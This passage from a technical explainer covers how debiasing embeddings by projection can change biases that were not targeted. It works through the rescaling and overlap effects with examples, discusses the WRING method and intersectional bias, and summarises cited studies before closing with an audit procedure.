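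Small differences between embedding models mean little here. The true top 100 contains 49 men and 51 women, so finding or missing one man changes the gap by about two points. After scrubbing, the gap is 12.9 points for RoBERTa and 15.0 for BERT. Both models found the same number of qualified women, and RoBERTa's gap is smaller only because it missed one more qualified man.

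## Effects on groups and concepts that were not debiased

Removing gender from an embedding can also change how strongly the embedding is associated with race, age or anything else it represents. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *WRING Out the Bias*, found that projection often strengthens these other associations in image-text models. Co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says in MIT News' *Solving the "Whac-a-mole dilemma"* (2026) that removing racial bias could, for example, amplify gender bias in a search for pictures of clinical staff.

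### Why shortening a vector raises its similarities

Gerych and colleagues define the bias of a query v between two groups as a difference of cosines:

bias(v) = cos(v, d₁) − cos(v, d₂)

Let d₁ and d₂ be vectors of length 1 for two groups that the edit does not target, such as older and younger people, and let Pv be the part of v that projection removes. The bias is

v·(d₁ − d₂)/‖v‖ before the edit and (v − Pv)·(d₁ − d₂)/‖v − Pv‖ after it.

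Splitting the numerator of the edited version gives

bias after = (‖v‖/‖v − Pv‖) × bias before + Pv·(d₂ − d₁)/‖v − Pv‖.

The rescaling factor ‖v‖/‖v − Pv‖ arises because cosine similarity divides by a vector's length, and projection shortens the vector. The factor is greater than 1 whenever projection removes anything. The overlap term after the plus sign is zero if both d₁ and d₂ are orthogonal to the removed subspace.

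Removing gender along (1, 0, 0) from the nurse vector (0.48, 0.64, 0.60) leaves a length of 0.877, so rescaling to unit length multiplies the remaining components by a factor of 1/0.877 = 1.14. If older people lie along (0, 1, 0) and younger people along (0, 0, 1), the bias towards older people rises from 0.040 to 0.046. Removing only half the gender component (θ = 0.5) lowers the factor to 1.10, which avoids less than a third of the increase. For an occupation word with the average gender component of 0.08, the factor is only 1.003.

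The overlap term can have a much larger effect. Suppose the direction for older people is (0.28, 0.96, 0), which leans female. The bias towards them is 0.149 before the edit and 0.016 after it. If their direction leans male instead, (−0.28, 0.96, 0), the bias changes from −0.120 to the same 0.016. The edited query has no gender component, so the gender part of the age direction no longer affects the result. The edit can therefore reduce a bias, as it does here, or reveal one that gender had been cancelling out.

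### When the factor affects a decision

Rescaling a single query multiplies its similarity to every stored item by the same number, so it can't reorder the results, but it can change which ones pass a fixed threshold. The nurse query originally has a similarity of 0.64 to an item at (0, 1, 0) and 0.60 to one at (0, 0, 1), so neither passes a threshold of 0.7. After full removal, the similarities are 0.73 and 0.68, so only the item on the "older" side passes.

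Rescaling can also change an outcome when a system compares vectors that were rescaled by different factors. For example, an image classifier compares one picture with several captions, and the caption vector that lost the largest component is scaled up the most. A search engine that edits and renormalises its stored page vectors has the same problem, since each page has its own factor.

Unnormalised dot products avoid the factor altogether. They don't avoid every side effect, however, because removing a component changes the ranking even without rescaling. Suppose that picture embeddings vary equally in all directions, and let u be a direction of length 1 that is orthogonal to the removed subspace. Across the pictures, the correlation between the query's score and the component along u is

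v·u/‖v‖ before removal and v·u/‖v − Pv‖ after it.

The same factor appears again, this time because gender no longer affects the ranking and the other features therefore affect it more. For the nurse query and the second coordinate, the correlation rises from 0.64 to 0.73, so the top results lean further towards older people whether the engine uses cosines or dot products.

### Replacing the removed part

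Gerych and colleagues' alternative, WRING (weighted rotational debiasing), replaces the removed part with a vector of the same length that favours no group:

v' = v − Pv + ‖Pv‖w

The vector w has length 1, lies in the removed subspace and is equally similar to every group vector. It is A(AᵀA)⁻¹**1** scaled to length 1, where the columns of the matrix A are the group vectors and **1** is a column of ones. For two group vectors of length 1, w is their sum, scaled to length 1.

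The new vector is as long as the old one, so there is no rescaling factor. The bias between d₁ and d₂ becomes

bias before + [Pv·(d₂ − d₁) + ‖Pv‖ w·(d₁ − d₂)]/‖v‖,

and the expression in brackets is zero if the other concept is orthogonal to the subspace. If it isn't, the bias can still change in either direction.

The earlier picture of a male doctor in a corridor illustrates the replacement. The two prompts were (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), so w = (1, 0, 0), which points along the "doctor" coordinate.

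| Edit, with the result scaled to length 1 | Doctor | Gender | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Remove the difference between the prompts | 0.68 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Remove the span of both prompts | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| WRING | 0.77 | 0 | 0.64 |

WRING leaves the corridor component unchanged but increases the doctor component from 0.60 to 0.77. The method transfers the length of the gender component to whatever the group vectors have in common. If what they share is associated with age or another attribute, that association can grow.

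The effect also depends on which subspace is removed. In the table, removing the span multiplies the corridor component by 1.56, whereas removing only the difference multiplies it by 1.14. Gerych and colleagues compare WRING with projecting out the whole span, so projecting out only the difference might have produced smaller side effects than the ones they found.

### Results on faces and dogs

Gerych and colleagues ran their main experiments on three CLIP models and three image collections. For the faces in FairFace and CelebA, they removed gender and measured racial bias, then did the reverse, using query words such as "attractive", "bossy" and "exotic". For the dogs in Spawrious, the two concepts were breed and background, with queries such as "wagging tail". They measured bias as the largest difference between a group's share of the top results and its share of the whole collection.

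Group directions were estimated either from captions or from the average embedding of each group's pictures. The table shows results for the picture-based directions. The last two columns give the change in bias on the concept the edit did not target.

| CLIP model | Target bias, unedited | Target bias, projection | Target bias, WRING | Change in other bias, projection | Change in other bias, WRING |
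|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 0.167 | 0.048 | 0.048 | +26.7% | +0.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.135 | 0.047 | 0.045 | +20.8% | −1.5% |
| ViT-L/14, trained on LAION-2B | 0.145 | 0.040 | 0.044 | +5.3% | +1.6% |

Both methods removed about two thirds or more of the target bias, but WRING changed the other bias far less than projection did. Projection's effect on the other bias also varied more, with standard deviations of 16 to 21 percentage points, compared with 2 to 4 for WRING. In the third model, the average increase under projection was small relative to its standard deviation.

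With directions from captions, projection changed the other bias by less than 1%, but it also did little to reduce the target bias, which fell from 0.167 to 0.150 in the first model and rose in the other two. One likely reason for the difference between caption and picture directions is that the caption method subtracts neutral captions such as "a person in a white shirt", which removes much of the shared content before projection. The group averages of pictures still contain everything the pictures have in common, so projecting them out removes more of each query.

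The individual results cover 54 combinations of model, query type and concept. WRING's side effect was smaller than projection's in 51 of them. The largest differences came from removing race on CelebA. For behaviour words in ViT-L/14, projection changed the gender imbalance by 20.5 percentage points and WRING by 0.5. (The unit is inferred from the averages above.) The original imbalance was 17.7 points and can't fall below zero, so projection must have more than doubled it. CelebA has no race labels, so Gerych and colleagues used CLIP's own predictions of who was Black or white.

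WRING can also replace the projection step in *BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a method that finds separate group directions for each query. On FairFace, this change again reduced the side effects while still lowering the target bias.

### Where WRING does less well

In a test of hair-colour classification on CelebA, Gerych and colleagues removed gender and measured the accuracy gap between groups for four attributes.

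| Attribute | Unedited | Projection | WRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (target) | 17.0 points | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| Age | 1.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Skin tone | 5.3 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Nose shape | 5.0 | 7.3 | 5.2 |

WRING did best on gender and barely changed the gap for nose shape. But the gap for skin tone grew by 3.6 points, three times as much as under projection, and the gap for age more than doubled. Accuracy for the worst-off skin-tone group fell only from 86.4% to 85.0%, so much of the wider gap must come from higher accuracy for the other group. Still, these results don't support the claim that WRING generally leaves other attributes unchanged.

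The concepts in the fashion collection (colour, season and intended gender) overlap more than those in the other collections. The highest average cosine between concepts is 0.23, compared with less than 0.03 for faces and dogs. Gerych and colleagues conclude that WRING consistently maintains accuracy on the fashion collection, but their table shows large exceptions. For tops in ViT-B/32, retrieval accuracy fell from 0.438 to 0.141 when WRING removed season using captions. For tops in the LAION model, it fell from 0.813 to 0.632 when WRING removed colour using pictures, while projection lowered it only to 0.771.

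The formula also requires group vectors that share some content. Along a single direction such as she − he, only the zero vector is equally similar to both ends, so there is nothing to put back. The replacement always has a positive sign, so a query pointing away from the shared content ends up pointing towards it. According to MIT News, the method is so far largely limited to CLIP-type models, and Gerych describes generative language models as the next step.

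### People who belong to several groups

Removing gender and race separately can leave a bias against Black women intact. Suppose embeddings have three coordinates. The first is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the second is 1 for Black people and −1 for white people. The third is 1 for Black women and white men, and −1 for Black men and white women. If the four groups are equally large, the third coordinate averages zero within each gender and each race. The gender direction is therefore (1, 0, 0) and the race direction is (0, 1, 0), so removing both leaves the third coordinate unchanged.

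An employer who then selects everyone with a negative third coordinate hires half of the women and half of the Black applicants, but no Black women. Separate checks for gender and race would not detect this. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) cites a general result by Kearns and colleagues that fairness for separate groups doesn't guarantee fairness for their intersections.

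Estimating the subspace from the averages of all four groups solves this problem for linear models. Lian and colleagues do something similar with prompts for combined groups. Computing the averages requires examples of every combination, which are scarcest for the smallest groups.

Cheng, Kim and Liu (2022), in *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry*, give "hair weaves" as a term stereotypically associated with African American women but with neither African Americans nor women in general. They tested several ways of combining the separate bias subspaces in word2vec vectors trained on Reddit. Adding or averaging the subspaces gave worse scores for intersectional bias than no debiasing.

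Removing the sum of two bias directions can introduce a new bias. For example, if the gender direction is (1, 0) and the race direction is (0, 1), their sum, scaled to length 1, is (0.707, 0.707). Removing this direction from a word with only a gender component, (0.4, 0), gives (0.2, −0.2). The word keeps half of its gender component and gains a racial association.

Cheng, Kim and Liu's method, JoSEC, removes the single direction closest to all the separate subspaces. It had the best intersectional score on MAC, the cosine-distance measure that Manzini and colleagues used. But in a toxicity classifier, the gap in error rates barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22 for gender, 0.64 to 0.66 for race and 0.37 to 0.39 for religion.

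### Subtraction, full projection and partial projection

In *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (January 2026), Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag compared three edits on combined identities. They represented each identity by adding or concatenating the vectors of a gender word and a race word, which gave more than 1,600 combinations. They removed the directions for warmth and competence, which a theory in social psychology uses to describe stereotypes of any group. They derived each direction from 15 pairs of opposites, such as "able" and "unable".

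Subtraction takes the same vector b away from every embedding, regardless of the embedding's component along b. Partial projection is the damped version of projection that Dev and Phillips proposed. The coherence score is the rank correlation between an identity's similarities to warmth and competence words before the edit and the same similarities after it. The analogy score is the share of analogies that the edited vectors complete correctly.

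| Embedding | Coherence: subtraction | Coherence: full | Coherence: partial | Analogies: subtraction | Analogies: full | Analogies: partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.9985 | 0.9985 | 0.9996 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| GloVe | 0.9986 | 0.9986 | 0.9993 | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.087 |
| Numberbatch | 0.9983 | 0.9982 | 0.9985 | 0.115 | 0.141 | 0.125 |

Partial projection preserved the rankings best but had the lowest analogy scores for word2vec and GloVe. Full projection had the highest analogy score for Numberbatch, an embedding built partly from a knowledge graph. Adding and concatenating gave similar results. Kocadag and colleagues conclude that the approach extends to intersectional identities without much loss of quality.

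The experiment gives little evidence of whether the edits reduced bias, because neither score measures the bias that remains. Unedited vectors would get a perfect coherence score. Subtracting the same vector b from two groups' vectors leaves the difference between them unchanged, since (x − b) − (y − b) = x − y. The analogies are also hard to interpret because Kocadag and colleagues paired the identities at random.

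Their way of building identities, by adding word vectors, also cannot capture associations specific to Black women, such as "hair weaves". The dot product of any word with the sum of "Black" and "woman" is its dot product with "Black" plus its dot product with "woman", so the sum adds nothing specific to the combination. Names such as Aisha and Keisha, which Cheng, Kim and Liu used in their evaluation, can capture these associations because the embedding learned the names from text about particular people.

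### How common side effects are

Chand and colleagues tested four debiasing methods on ten language models. Two of the methods apply full projection to a model's internal vectors, one at a single layer and the other at the last five layers. In each experiment, the researchers targeted one type of bias (gender, race, religion or profession), then measured the effects on all four with StereoSet, a benchmark of stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and irrelevant sentences. The overall score is higher when a model prefers relevant sentences to irrelevant ones and has no preference between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped ones.

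Across the four methods, the target attribute's score improved significantly in 20.6% of experiments, and other attributes' scores got significantly worse in 31.5% of checks. Projection at one layer reduced its target's stereotype score in only 35% of runs, so some of the harm to other attributes came from edits that didn't reduce bias on their target. Religion scores varied most, but the religion test has only 78 examples, so the 95% interval around a stereotype score of 50 is about plus or minus 11 points.

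Studies of other kinds of model also suggest that side effects are common but depend on the method. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which improving fairness for one attribute reduced it for others in 57.5% of scenarios on average. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) compares methods for tabular data. Five of them had negative side effects of no more than 5%, while those of Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate were worse.

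Side effects can also be negligible or beneficial. *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP* (Cheng, Ge and Liu, 2022) found that hard debiasing for gender barely changed the MAC for race, from 0.892 to 0.894. The order of edits mattered more. Removing the race direction alone improved the MAC for race to 0.925, as in the test by Manzini and colleagues, but removing gender first and then race left it at 0.892.

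They also trained toxicity classifiers with a fairness constraint for one attribute at a time. The grid of results is a good model for an audit, although the method isn't projection. Each number is the sum of the differences between group error rates and the overall error rate, so lower is better.

| Attribute targeted | Gender bias | Racial bias | Religious bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 66.0 | 41.2 |
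| Gender | 5.5 | 47.8 | 26.5 |
| Race | 7.8 | 39.6 | 35.0 |
| Religion | 11.3 | 66.5 | 26.4 |

Targeting gender reduced all three biases, and reduced religious bias almost as much as targeting religion did. Targeting religion slightly increased the other two.

### Auditing attributes that were not targeted

An audit of an edited embedding can follow the same pattern:

1. List the attributes that could matter in the application, including combinations such as older women, and collect labels for them. For pictures, include features such as background and lighting.
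2. Compute the cosine between the removed direction and each other attribute's direction. Large values show where the overlap term could have a strong effect.
3. Measure every group's results in the complete system before the edit.
4. Apply the edit, repeat the measurements on the same people or queries, and record whether each gap grew or shrank. Averages of unsigned changes hide the difference between harm and improvement.
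5. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling, as in the sweep over θ, and confirm any apparent side effect on fresh data, because testing many attributes produces some false alarms.
6. Decide in advance how much worse any group's results may get, and reject the edit if it exceeds that limit.

Side effects are harder to detect in step 4 when groups are small. If two groups each have 50 qualified people and a true-positive rate of 80%, the standard error of the gap between their rates is 8 percentage points. An audit of that size could easily miss a side effect of 3.6 points, the amount WRING added for skin tone, although comparing the same people before and after the edit helps.

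An audit can't cover attributes that have no labels, but a team can compute the rescaling factor ‖v‖/‖v − Pv‖ for every query without labels. A factor of 1.003 means that rescaling is negligible. A factor of 1.5 means that projection removed 56% of the vector's squared length, so the subspace probably contains much more than the protected attribute.
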